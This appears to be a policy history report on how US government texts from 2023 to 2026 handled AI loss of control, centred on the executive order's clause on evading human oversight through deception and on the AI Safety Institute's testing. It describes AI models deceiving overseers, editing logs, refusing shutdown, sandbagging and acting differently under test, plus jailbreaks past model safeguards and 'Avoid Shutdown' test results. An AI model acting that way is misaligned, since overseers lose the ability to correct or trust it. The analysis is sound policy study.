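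The promise covered only major public releases of generative models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that used a new model only internally had not promised to test it, although a model could copy itself from the developer's computers before any customer saw it. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) found no standard for judging whether the companies kept their word, and the White House could not say when anyone would check. OSTP director Arati Prabhakar told Axios that officials' inability to tell whether an AI product was safe was "a bad place to be in".

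The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered much the same issues. Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, wrote in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the commitments were a valuable first step but had to lead to binding rules.

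Part of that happened in October. The four subjects on which Biden's order made developers report their test results closely match the July list:

| Commitments, July 2023 | Reporting duty, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Biological weapons |
| Cyber capabilities | Finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities |
| Use of tools, including control of physical systems | Use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events |
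| Models that copy themselves | "Self-replication or propagation" |
| Societal risks, such as bias | None |

The four subjects appear in the same sequence in both texts, so officials probably adapted one list from the other. The executive order did not require companies to run these tests, but a company that kept its July promise would have results on self-replication and now had to hand them over.

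Self-replication differs from evading control, however, because a criminal could order a model to copy itself, and the model would be obeying its user. The order added an item on models that deceive the people in charge of them, which the July commitments had lacked.

### The control clause, word by word

The control clause comes last of the three examples in the White House's definition of a dual-use foundation model, after weapons and cyberattacks.

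The word "permitting" means that a model qualifies if its abilities make evading human control possible, even if it has never done so and has no tendency to. Similarly, a model can meet the weapons example before anyone has built a weapon with it. This makes sense in a rule meant to catch danger early, but taken literally it could include any model that writes convincing lies, since such a model could help someone hide something. The definition therefore relies on the requirement of a serious risk to security, the economy or public health to exclude trivial cases.

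"Control or oversight" covers two abilities that people can lose separately, and the word "or" means that losing either is enough to meet the definition. Control is the ability to direct or stop a system, and oversight is the ability to see what it is doing. An engineer who has a working off switch and a false picture of the model's behaviour still has control in a narrow sense, but she doesn't know she has a reason to use it.

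The phrase "deception or obfuscation" limits the definition to evasion by those means. A model that reports passing a test it failed is deceiving people, while one that buries a harmful instruction in 50,000 lines of needlessly tangled code is obfuscating, even if every comment in the code is true.

The order does not define "deception" or "obfuscation", or specify whether deception has to be intentional. That could matter, because people disagree about whether models have intentions. A tester can partly avoid the dispute by looking for patterns. For example, a coding model might wrongly report success on 2 percent of tasks when nothing depends on the report, but on 30 percent when admitting failure would lead its developers to retrain it. Random error would not produce that difference, whether or not the model has intentions.

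### Who is doing the evading?

Because the clause uses the noun "evasion" rather than a verb with a subject, it could mean that the model escapes control by itself or that a person uses the model to escape somebody else's control.

The word "human" favours the first reading, because "human oversight" is a phrase used in discussions of machines. Nobody would normally use it for the work of bank auditors, since the bankers they check are human too. The reporting duty on self-replication also suggests that the drafters had thought about models acting alone.

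Other parts of the order favour the second reading. The examples next to the control clause concern people who want help with weapons or cyberattacks. The next sentence describes safeguards meant to stop "users from taking advantage of" a model's unsafe capabilities. Such safeguards might stop a user seeking help with fraud, but they do nothing about a model that deceives its own developer. The order's opening statement of purpose also concerns "irresponsible use" and does not mention loss of control.

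The clause does not restrict who evades control, so it most naturally covers both a model that does so itself and a person who does so with a model's help. The drafters were probably thinking mainly of the model, because "evasion of human control" would be a strange way to describe ordinary fraud. The choice of reading affects what a developer has to test. To test for misuse by a person, testers would try to fool an auditor with the model's help. To test the model's own behavior, they would give it a task, a monitor and a reason to hide something, and watch what it did. A company could run only the auditor test and still claim to have dealt with the clause. Trump revoked the order before any court had to settle the matter.

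### Four cases

Four invented cases show how far the clause matches loss of control:

| Case | Does the clause apply? | Is it loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| A coding model edits activity logs so that engineers don't see it copying files they told it to leave alone | Yes | Yes |
| A trader has a model write false records that hide his losses from the bank's auditors | Yes, if the evader can be a person | No, the model does what the trader wants |
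| A model that runs a warehouse openly refuses to shut down and locks the engineers out | No, it deceives nobody | Yes |
| A benefits office relies on a model until no employee knows how to check its decisions | No | Only if the model also starts to act against the office's intentions |

The clause covers the trader's case, which is not a loss of control, but does not cover the warehouse, which is. A lawyer could still argue that the definition as a whole covers the warehouse, since its three examples are only illustrations and a model that openly defied its operators might pose a serious risk to security. But someone who read only the examples would not learn that the government was worried about open defiance.

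There is a reasonable case for singling out deception, because ordinary testing may miss it completely. Open refusal is easy to see, and people can usually respond by cutting the power. A government that wants early warning therefore has most to gain from asking about deception. This argument fails for a model that can prevent people from stopping it, because such a model could refuse openly and keep running.

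The benefits office is harder to cover with a rule about models, because the problem can get worse without any change to the software. Employees retire, managers don't replace them, and after ten years the office can't turn the software off without leaving thousands of people unpaid. Part of the remedy would be a rule for the office, such as a requirement to keep trained staff.

The clause also excludes honest mistakes. If a model misreads a sensor and confidently gives an engineer the wrong temperature, she has a false belief, but few people would call that evasion. The mistake may do just as much harm, but regulators already have methods for machines that make mistakes. Those methods were designed on the assumption that the machine isn't trying to beat the test.

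### The Bletchley Declaration

Two days after Biden signed the order, the United States endorsed a broader description of the problem. At Britain's AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. According to the declaration, substantial risks from the most capable models may arise from intentional misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also calls for plans to prevent "misuse and issues of control".

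This wording settles the question that the order left open. It lists misuse and control separately, so the trader falls under misuse and the coding model under control. It also does not require deception, so it covers the warehouse and probably honest error. It still excludes the benefits office, at least as long as the model does what people intended.

This broad wording is also vague. Even a chatbot that answers in English after a user has asked for French has an issue of control relating to human intent. The declaration does refer to "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", so the signatories evidently had more serious failures in mind, but they did not describe how such harm would come about. They also did not say whose intent matters, though the developer, the user and the public may want different things from the same model. An expert quoted in *Comment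 on the Bletchley Declaration*, published by CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, pointed out that "key aspects of AI alignment remain under-defined".

The declaration created no legal duties. The signatories encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting harmful capabilities, and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. Fortune (2023) described it as mostly a "pretty good snapshot" of what the governments then understood.

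Readers' criticisms of the declaration depended on which risks worried them. A commenter on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave the wording a B+ but noted that it did not mention an AI takeover. In reactions the Science Media Centre collected for journalists, one expert thought that faked media before elections and biased outputs were more urgent than the "still distant" risks of general AI.

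The declaration is weaker evidence of what American officials believed than the order is, because the governments of China, Saudi Arabia, France and the United States all had to accept the text, and American negotiators may have wanted something stronger or more precise. Its value lies partly in that agreement. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected statements by officials and experts in both countries and put the passage on control first among the joint statements. Most of the other joint statements on safety that they found came from meetings of scientists, who cannot commit a government.

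### What happened to the concern at NIST

Biden's order directed NIST to turn broad language into guidance that developers could use. On 26 July 2024, NIST released two voluntary guidance documents that a reader might expect to cover loss of control.

The first was a profile for generative AI, also called AI 600-1, which adapts NIST's 2023 risk framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists 12 risks in this profile, including false but confident answers, breaches of privacy and environmental damage. Loss of control is not among them. The closest is "Human-AI Configuration", which covers people who trust a system too much, treat it as human or become emotionally attached to it. This risk comes from people's mistaken beliefs about the system, even if the system does nothing to mislead them.

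NIST had published a draft for comment on 29 April. The National Law Review reproduced a version of the list, apparently from that draft, which included two problems under the same heading that are not in the final list: misaligned or badly specified goals, and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems". The second phrase is very close to the control clause, and it clearly refers to the system's own behaviour.

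NIST did not explain these two deletions in the profile, but a general rule it stated there may account for them. The profile covered only risks with existing evidence and did not consider "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced systems. MIRI (2024) addressed such risks in its comments to NIST on generative AI, listing ways a misaligned system might escape control, such as sabotaging security systems to reduce oversight or secretly moving its weights to a less secure computer. MIRI wrote that these risks might seem speculative, but that leading developers were already monitoring them.

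NIST also applied its rule unevenly. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons come first on the list of 12. Yet the profile reports that in recent studies of biological attacks, language models gave people minimal help beyond what a search engine could, and it acknowledges that some of the abilities it describes "lie beyond the reach" of existing tools. If a possible future ability was enough to include weapons, it could have been enough to include deception. The reason for the difference may be that the order assigned several agencies specific work on weapons but nobody specific work on the control clause.

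The profile also quotes the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model only through the words about a wide range of contexts, omitting the part about serious risk and all three examples.

The second document, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guide *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2024), quotes the control clause in full in a note. But in its list of ways people might misuse a model, the third example omits human control and describes the risk that models will "aid deception and obfuscation". NIST's web page on its work under the order describes the risk even more clearly, as "helping bad actors to carry out malicious activity in a deceptive and obfuscated manner". NIST, which was responsible for guidance, had thus read the clause as describing evasion by a person.

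The draft is a guide to misuse, so it concentrates on people, and it explicitly excludes accidental harm. It recommends that developers list threat profiles, each with a malicious person, an ability that person might exploit and a harmful task. A model that deceives its developer does not fit such a profile, because there is no malicious person. Some of the advice would still help against such a model. For example, protections against copying large amounts of data off the company's computers would make it harder for a thief to steal the weights or for a model to send them out.

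The draft also suggests that developers start with cheap tests that may show a model lacks a dangerous ability, and move on to expensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying. This saves money if the model performs as well as it can on every test, but if it does badly on purpose, the developer may stop after the first round.

In January 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute published a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It still quotes the order's whole definition, but its list of possible misuses no longer includes deception and obfuscation. It has new appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks, the subjects of the order's first two examples, but none on the third, evasion of human control.

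This narrowing could have had legal consequences. Companies were to report tests of self-replication only until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, and then to report results based on that guidance. The misuse draft cites the part of the order that asked for the guidance. If NIST had finalized the draft and issued no separate guide, the only explicit reporting duty that touched on models acting alone could have been replaced by guidance that left them out. The draft was not yet final when Trump revoked the order.

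### Biden's speeches

Biden did not always explain what he meant when he spoke about the danger of AI. His clearest reference to AI surpassing humans came at the Air Force Academy's graduation on 1 June 2023, before the voluntary commitments and the executive order. He told the cadets that he had met leading AI scientists and that some were very worried AI could overtake human thinking and planning, but he did not say whether he shared their worry.

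At the United Nations that September he said governments had to make sure people governed AI, not the other way round. This might refer to loss of control, but it could equally be a general call for regulation. In his farewell address of 15 January 2025 he called AI perhaps the most consequential technology of all time, and warned that without safeguards it could threaten Americans' rights, privacy, work and security. He also wanted America, not China, to lead its development.

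None of these speeches describes a model that deceives its developers or resists being switched off, so the clause in his order was more specific than anything he said in them. This difference is unsurprising because a president has little reason to explain a definition to the public, and officials can put a technical concern into an order without expecting voters to notice it. It is also a reason not to treat the clause as evidence of the president's own view.

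### The Gladstone report

The most alarming document connected to the executive branch was an action plan that the State Department commissioned from a contractor, Gladstone AI, in late 2022. The company published it in early 2024. The plan focused on two dangers, the use of AI as a weapon and loss of control, and warned that in the worst case they could threaten humanity with extinction. Its recommendations included a new federal agency to license the most advanced models and a legal limit on the compute anyone could use to train one.

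The report was not government policy. It carries a notice that it does not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government, and the administration did not propose the agency or the limit. If it had been policy, it would have been the strongest commitment on loss of control in the period.

The timing is still some evidence. The department signed the contract about a year before the order, so at least one office was already interested in the subject.

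News coverage tended to describe the plan as government-commissioned. That was true, but it made it easy to mistake the plan's warning for an official statement and so overestimate how far the Biden administration's own warnings went.

### How specialists read the clause

Three days after Biden signed the order, CNAS researchers commented on it passage by passage in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). Scharre called all three example risks "somewhat speculative". He added that the best existing models had shown early signs of the abilities involved, suggesting that future systems could have them.

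His comment treats evasion of control as a risk comparable to weapons and cyberattacks. This is a useful corrective to dismissing only evasion of control as science fiction, because in 2023 nobody had shown that a model could substantially help an untrained person build a biological weapon either.

Other specialists overlooked the clause. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that governments have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. It wrongly describes the order as limited to issues such as fraud, disinformation, cybersecurity and jobs, when the order also covers weapons and the evasion of human control. Its larger point, that the order did not confront the risk of extinction, is sound.

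*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* sorted the order's risks into categories. The closest to loss of control was "Autonomous Unsafe Operation of Systems", which it grouped under "Operational Misuses" with automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as medicine. That grouping suggests that the danger lay in a person's decision to let a model run something without supervision.

These readers had some excuse, because the clause on loss of control was easy to overlook. It is 14 words long, in the eleventh of 33 definitions, and no other part of the order explains it.

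The word "speculative" is less accurate now than when it was written. During 2025, developers and outside testers repeatedly found that leading models misled the people supervising them. In some tests, models took actions they knew were forbidden and then denied it. In others, they did badly on purpose, or behaved better once they recognised they were being tested. Most of these experiments gave the model a reason to deceive, so they are better evidence that models can deceive than of how often they do so in everyday work. But the clause is about what a model can do, and the "rogue behavior" that Klare described in 2026 is further evidence of that.

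### How far each text went

The order went furthest in law, but not as far as its clause on evasion of control suggests on its own. The clause helps define a class of models, but the order never defines loss of control itself. Compute thresholds, rather than the clause, determined which companies had to report, and the duty most directly relevant to a model acting alone concerned self-replication.

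| Text | What it did with loss of control | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Named self-replication; companies promised to test for it | None in law |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Put evasion of control into a definition; required reports on any self-replication tests | Legal duty until January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Named "issues of control" and separated them from misuse | Political promise |
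| Gladstone report, early 2024 | Made it one of two central dangers; proposed strict legal limits | None; contractor's views |
| AI 600-1, July 2024 | Left it out of the list of risks | Voluntary guidance |
| AI 800-1, drafts of July 2024 and January 2025 | Quoted the clause but dealt only with misuse | Draft of voluntary guidance |
| Biden's speeches, 2023 to January 2025 | Mentioned scientists' worry that AI could overtake people | None |

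## AI safety as a government task: the AI Safety Institute

Biden's order included the evasion of human control in a definition, but it did not identify which models were capable of it. On 1 November 2023, two days after he signed the order, his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), an office that could investigate this.

The institute's name used "safety" in a newer sense, to mean a field of work with a director, staff and a budget. Trump's 2020 order on government AI and NIST's risk framework had used the word for a property of a system, as when a medicine is called safe. "AI safety" may therefore come to mean whatever the institute has the money, access and methods to test.

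### Legal basis and budget

The Department of Commerce (2023) wanted the institute to lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". It would help develop standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers places to study emerging risks. The announcement did not mention loss of control, weapons or cyberattacks.

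The department placed the institute inside NIST, which cannot fine a company or take its product off the market. Congress had not passed a law to create the institute. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* warned that officials could therefore change its scope or abolish it by departmental decision alone.

Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Senate Democrats, who called it a "down payment". If each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for at most 40 people, with nothing left for computing. The Center for AI Policy noted that Britain, the European Union, Canada and Singapore had all announced more for their own institutes. NIST's overall budget fell by more than 10 percent in the same year, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). NIST asked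 for another $47.7 million to work on AI, and Public Knowledge (2025) and other organisations urged Congress to grant the request.

### The leaders, and unease at NIST

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named the institute's first two leaders in February 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the director, had worked on Biden's order at the White House, where she dealt with competition, privacy, workers and consumers, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, had led NIST's work on its risk framework.

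In April Raimondo added Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. He had run a team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models, and had founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit with the same aim. He had also started a project that became METR, an organisation that tests advanced models. His appointment gave the institute a leader with close ties to research on loss of control, but his official duties were narrower. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* describes them as testing models for "capabilities of national security concern" and advising on how to reduce the risks.

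The press was more interested in his opinions. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) called him an "AI 'doomer'" because he had once put the chance of AI development ending in doom at 50 percent. A month earlier, VentureBeat had reported that NIST staff were threatening to resign over his expected appointment. They reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about an AI catastrophe, would compromise the institute's objectivity. The story relied on at least two anonymous sources, so it is weak evidence of how many NIST staff shared this fear.

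Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the order's work on weapons. But he understood why NIST's scientists might be apprehensive, since nobody had much experience evaluating "hypothetical risks from general purpose models".

This scientific worry is more serious than the one about Christiano's beliefs. A laboratory can check a thermometer against a known temperature, but testers had no comparable reference for measuring a model's ability to escape its developers' control. By contrast, two testers who give very different odds of catastrophe can still agree on whether a model broke into a particular server.

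The institute published its strategic vision in May 2024. NIST summarised its two core principles as beneficial AI depends on AI safety, and AI safety depends on science. The first would appeal to officials who wanted safety mainly because it helps people adopt AI, and the second to NIST's scientists. Neither principle specifies which harms count as safety problems, so it is unclear from them whether the institute's work included loss of control.

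### Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with two developers. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements set out how the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements, though it had no power to require them.

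Many more organisations joined a consortium on AI safety, which was a much smaller commitment than handing over an unreleased model. The Department of Commerce said the consortium had about 280 members a year after Biden's order. Fortune (2025) reported that Google, Apple and Meta had signed up to help with guidelines and standards, while Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla had not.

### What the joint tests found

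The American and British institutes tested two models before their release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They published the results in November and December 2024.

Most of the tests treated the model as an agent, which takes a series of steps towards a goal. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of its steps so far. The model proposed a command, and the software ran it on an isolated virtual computer and added the result to the record. This continued until the model finished or ran out of time.

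US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four subjects. The American testers assessed its biology skills with practical questions about laboratory research. Without tools, the model did much worse than human experts on everything except reading tables. With tools, it did better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The most worrying result was that variants of publicly known tricks got past the model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. The model then complied with most harmful requests in every category the testers tried. They noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models.

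US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested o1 on three of the four subjects, leaving out safeguards. In cybersecurity, the American testers gave the model 40 challenges from hacking competitions, with ten attempts at each. It succeeded in 35 percent of all attempts. It solved 45 percent of the challenges at least once, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier model. Experts from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency also read records of the attempts to judge how realistic the challenges were.

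The third subject was AI development. The American testers asked each model to improve a small machine-learning program, for example one that identifies sea creatures in photographs, and scored it on this scale:

score = (agent's result − starting result) ÷ (best human result − starting result)

If the original program identifies 60 percent of the photographs correctly and the best human version identifies 90 percent, an agent that reaches 75 percent scores 50 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 57 percent and o1 averaged 48 percent.

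The two reports show how rough these measurements were. Both used the older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a reference, and it averaged 46 percent in the first report and 30 percent in the second. The testers had changed the limits on each attempt, and the second results table has one task fewer. The 16-point difference between the same model's two scores is larger than the nine-point difference between the upgraded Sonnet (57 percent) and o1 (48 percent).

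Both reports warn readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release", and the AI Safety Institute did not assess whether the models were safe overall. The warning was reasonable because the testers had limited time and users would probably find ways to get more out of the models.

### Was autonomy a danger or a skill?

Neither test treated loss of control as a separate subject. The testers said they measured skill at AI development because faster progress makes it harder to build a reliable science of AI safety, and because someone might misuse a general-purpose model to help build a specialised one for cyberattacks. Neither reason concerns a model that improves its successors until people can no longer control them, although the 2016 research plan had raised a similar possibility.

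The o1 report includes one exercise directly relevant to loss of control. In "Avoid Shutdown", the British testers asked the model to make sure that a program would write a certain value to a file after they had shut the model down. An adversary might try to stop the program in the meantime. The task had 28 versions, each of which would take a human expert five to 30 minutes.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Versions solved at least once in ten attempts |
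|---|---|---|
| o1 | 11% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 21% | 71% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 21% |

If every version were equally hard, an 11 percent success rate would give o1 about a 69 percent chance (1 − 0.89^10) of solving each one at least once in ten attempts. The actual figure is lower because some versions were harder than others. The left column is the better guide if the people in charge notice the first failed attempt and step in, and the right column is better if a model can keep trying unnoticed.

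The British institute classed this exercise as software engineering, alongside repairing a faulty server, so a model that became much better at surviving a shutdown would simply have scored higher in that category. The institute's report noted that METR, which Christiano had helped to start, had designed just over half of the groups of tasks. METR's methods were therefore part of official testing, but under a neutral heading.

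Testing skills first is reasonable because a model that cannot outlast a simple shutdown even when asked to is unlikely to do so on its own initiative. But once a model has the skill, testers also need to know whether it would use that skill against its developers' wishes. They could not learn this from the exercise, because the model was following instructions.

### The national security memorandum

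Biden signed a memorandum on AI and national security on 24 October 2024, between the release of the upgraded Sonnet and that of o1. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made AISI the government's main point of contact with private developers for voluntary safety testing. The institute also had to:

- try to test at least two of the most advanced models before their release, by 22 April 2025
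- issue guidance on testing and managing the risks of dual-use foundation models
- tell a developer if an agency found that its model could be used to do significant harm to public safety
- report its findings to the president by 21 July 2025, and every year after that

Other agencies had to share their test results with AISI within 30 days. The Energy Department kept responsibility for nuclear risks, and the National Security Agency would run secret tests of models' usefulness for cyberattacks.

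The memorandum was more specific about autonomy than the announcement of the institute. It listed "system autonomy" among the risks to assess, along with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Tests of the first two models had to measure whether the models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and automate the development and deployment of other models with dangerous capabilities.

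In these instructions, the president told a particular office to check by a set date whether models could build other dangerous models, a risk close to loss of control. Federal planners had asked for research on self-improving software in 2016, but no agency had been required to do any.

The word "malicious" leaves some doubt about what the testers should look for. If a thief tells an AI agent to empty strangers' bank accounts and leaves it to work unsupervised, the agent acts autonomously and does something malicious, but it is obeying the thief. A model that sabotages its developer's monitoring would also fit the phrase, and that would be loss of control. A model that does great damage while pursuing a harmless but badly specified goal might not fit, because nobody meant any harm, though the broader term "system autonomy" could cover it.

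The memorandum's definition of AI safety could cover it too. The definition treats safety as work that people do, describing it as the "mechanisms" they use to reduce harm from "malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents, and unintended behavior" of models. Behavior can be unintended without being deceptive. The memorandum also adopted the definitions in Biden's 2023 order, including its clause on the evasion of human control.

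The instructions on guidance were weaker. They listed five topics, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the use of models to harass or impersonate people, but did not list autonomy. The institute could add other topics, but its second draft of guidance for developers, in January 2025, still covered only misuse.

AISI had a duty to seek access to models, but the tests were "subject to private sector cooperation", so companies could refuse. The o1 test partly met the testing requirement. It covered hacking, biology and AI development, and the hacking agents worked without human help. The testers did not examine chemical weapons or malicious behaviour by the model itself as separate subjects.

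### The TRAINS task force and the international network

On 20 November 2024 the Commerce Department announced a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). AISI chaired it, and its first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. The task force gave AISI, a small office, access to government experts on subjects such as nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens, who often worked with classified information that AISI's own staff could not replace. The announcement listed nuclear, biological and chemical security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities as subjects. It did not list loss of control, perhaps because no department had an established group of experts on it.

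The same day, officials from nine countries and the European Union began the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The members included Britain, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration a year earlier, was not a member.

In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension, and general knowledge in 14 languages. These tests provided no evidence about whether the model was dangerous, and according to NIST, the institutes knew that models had probably become too good at some of them for the scores to mean much. They wanted to learn how to run a test together. This was a sensible start, because the American institute's scores had shifted when its staff changed the set-up, and three countries with different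 software could easily get different results for reasons unrelated to the model.

### An office with few powers

The four steps run from naming a risk to giving an office the task of handling it. By the end of 2024, the executive branch had taken the last step for AI safety by giving the task to the AI Safety Institute. For loss of control, it had taken that step only in part, through the memorandum's lines on autonomy.

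The AI Safety Institute could not make a company submit a model, run a particular test or delay a release. Biden's 2023 order required developers to report on tests, but only the ones they had chosen to run. Together, the order and the institute still gave the government no way to make a company test for loss of control.

Voluntary testing let the institute begin work without waiting for Congress, and a company may explain more about its model to scientists who want to measure it than to inspectors who might punish it. Voluntary testing also suited a time when measurements were too rough to serve as a legal standard. For example, a rule banning any model that scored above 40 percent on AI development would have prohibited the older Sonnet based on its November score but allowed it based on its December score.

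The main disadvantage of voluntary testing is that the companies most likely to cooperate are those that already take safety seriously, so the government learns least about the others. A developer that expects a bad result also has the strongest reason to refuse. The institute's influence depended on companies' goodwill and on support from the administration in office.

### From AISI to CAISI

That support became uncertain as soon as Trump returned to office. In February 2025, Fortune reported fears that layoffs at NIST could destroy the institute, because most of its staff were still on probation and so were easy to dismiss.

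The administration kept the office, but on 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes his complaint that people had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security".

Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described the decision as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) thought it moved the emphasis from safety to secure innovation. Carvao also found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because he promised both to uphold national security standards and not to limit innovators with them.

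MacKenzie's reading fits CAISI's functions well. According to SSTI, it would make voluntary agreements with developers, write guidelines on the security of AI systems, and be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. Biden's memorandum had used nearly the same phrase for AISI's role.

Carvao's reading fits the choice of risks better. The Commerce Department now wanted the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Biden's list had included those three and "system autonomy". The new list did not rule out work on autonomy, and the AI Action Plan a month later called for research on controlling AI. But a danger is hard to demonstrate before it has happened, which is when people want to detect it. The center was also supposed to look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign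 models, which requires some of the same methods as looking for it in American ones.

### The center in 2026

CAISI received $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Almeida (2026), the same sum Congress had allowed AISI two years earlier. In February it began an initiative on standards for AI agents, covering their security, how to identify them and how they work with other systems. The center thus returned to autonomous AI, treating it mainly as a product that needs common standards.

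The office later changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST describes the center's work as "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial SI systems". Ten years earlier, the White House had thought that worries about superintelligence should hardly affect policy. "SI" had since become the administration's ordinary term for AI, so the new name does not show that officials had come to share those worries.

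Other parts of the government took over some of the most important decisions. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. Weeks earlier, companies had been breached by what *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) called "rogue agents". Under Trump's June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers. That may be sensible for hacking, since the agency has far more expertise and money than the civilian office, but it leaves that office with less influence over the risk that officials took most seriously.

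By November the office looked weak. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) described it as "tiny" and said it had no permanent leader and no longer published its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which carried the same Associated Press story, reported that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Closer contact with the White House could help a small office get attention, but it could also make the staff reluctant to report a problem with a model that the president wanted to promote. Outsiders would find this hard to notice without published research.

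A bill in the House of Representatives would give the center the legal basis it has lacked since 2023. The text on Bill Sponsor uses the name CAISI and restores "safety" to the list of what the center should evaluate. A statute would make the center harder to abolish, but the bill would establish it "subject to the availability of appropriations", so it would still depend on Congress for money.

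## What drove the change: the explanations tested

The Biden administration's *Blueprint* of October 2022 did not discuss general AI. A year later, Biden signed an executive order with a definition that covered models able to evade human control. Journalists, politicians and former officials have attributed the change to better AI models, scientists' warnings, pressure from companies, advisers with philanthropic funding, diplomacy, and Biden and his aides' own interest in the subject.

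These explanations answer two different questions: why the White House began to treat AI risk as urgent, and why the order described one of those risks as "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Answering the first doesn't answer the second, just as a fire can explain why a city rewrote its building code but not why the code requires doors at least 90 centimetres wide. That figure more likely came from an engineer who already had a draft.

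The sequence of events rules out some answers to both questions:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2022 | OSTP asks for comments on a new edition of the research plan |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter calling for a six-month pause |
| 1 May 2023 | News breaks that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has left Google |
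| 4 May 2023 | Four chief executives meet officials at the White House |
| 23 May 2023 | The White House publishes the research plan, which names existential risk |
| 30 May 2023 | Scientists and executives sign a statement on the risk of extinction |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit |

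### ChatGPT and GPT-4

If new products drove the change, official attention should have jumped soon after companies released them, and White House accounts should give them as the reason. The record fits this explanation well. In March 2023, OSTP director Arati Prabhakar took a laptop into the Oval Office to show Biden what AI could do. *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024) attributes both this meeting and the later executive order to the fact that "ChatGPT had stunned the world". On 4 April, the president's council of science advisers met him privately to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI (Ambrose, *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*, 2023).

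An impressive AI system had not changed the White House's view in 2016. A Google DeepMind program beat one of the world's best Go players that March, and seven months later the White House still thought superintelligence should have little effect on policy. ChatGPT was different because officials and voters could try it themselves. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a Politico profile of deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed, describes cabinet members playing with it at a meeting in summer 2023. One of them asked it to make a bioweapon, which it couldn't do.

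The products explain the order's wording much less well. A ChatGPT user may see it write a passable essay and invent a source, but won't see it hide anything from its developers. An official who worried only about what he had seen these products do would have had no reason to write about AI evading human control.

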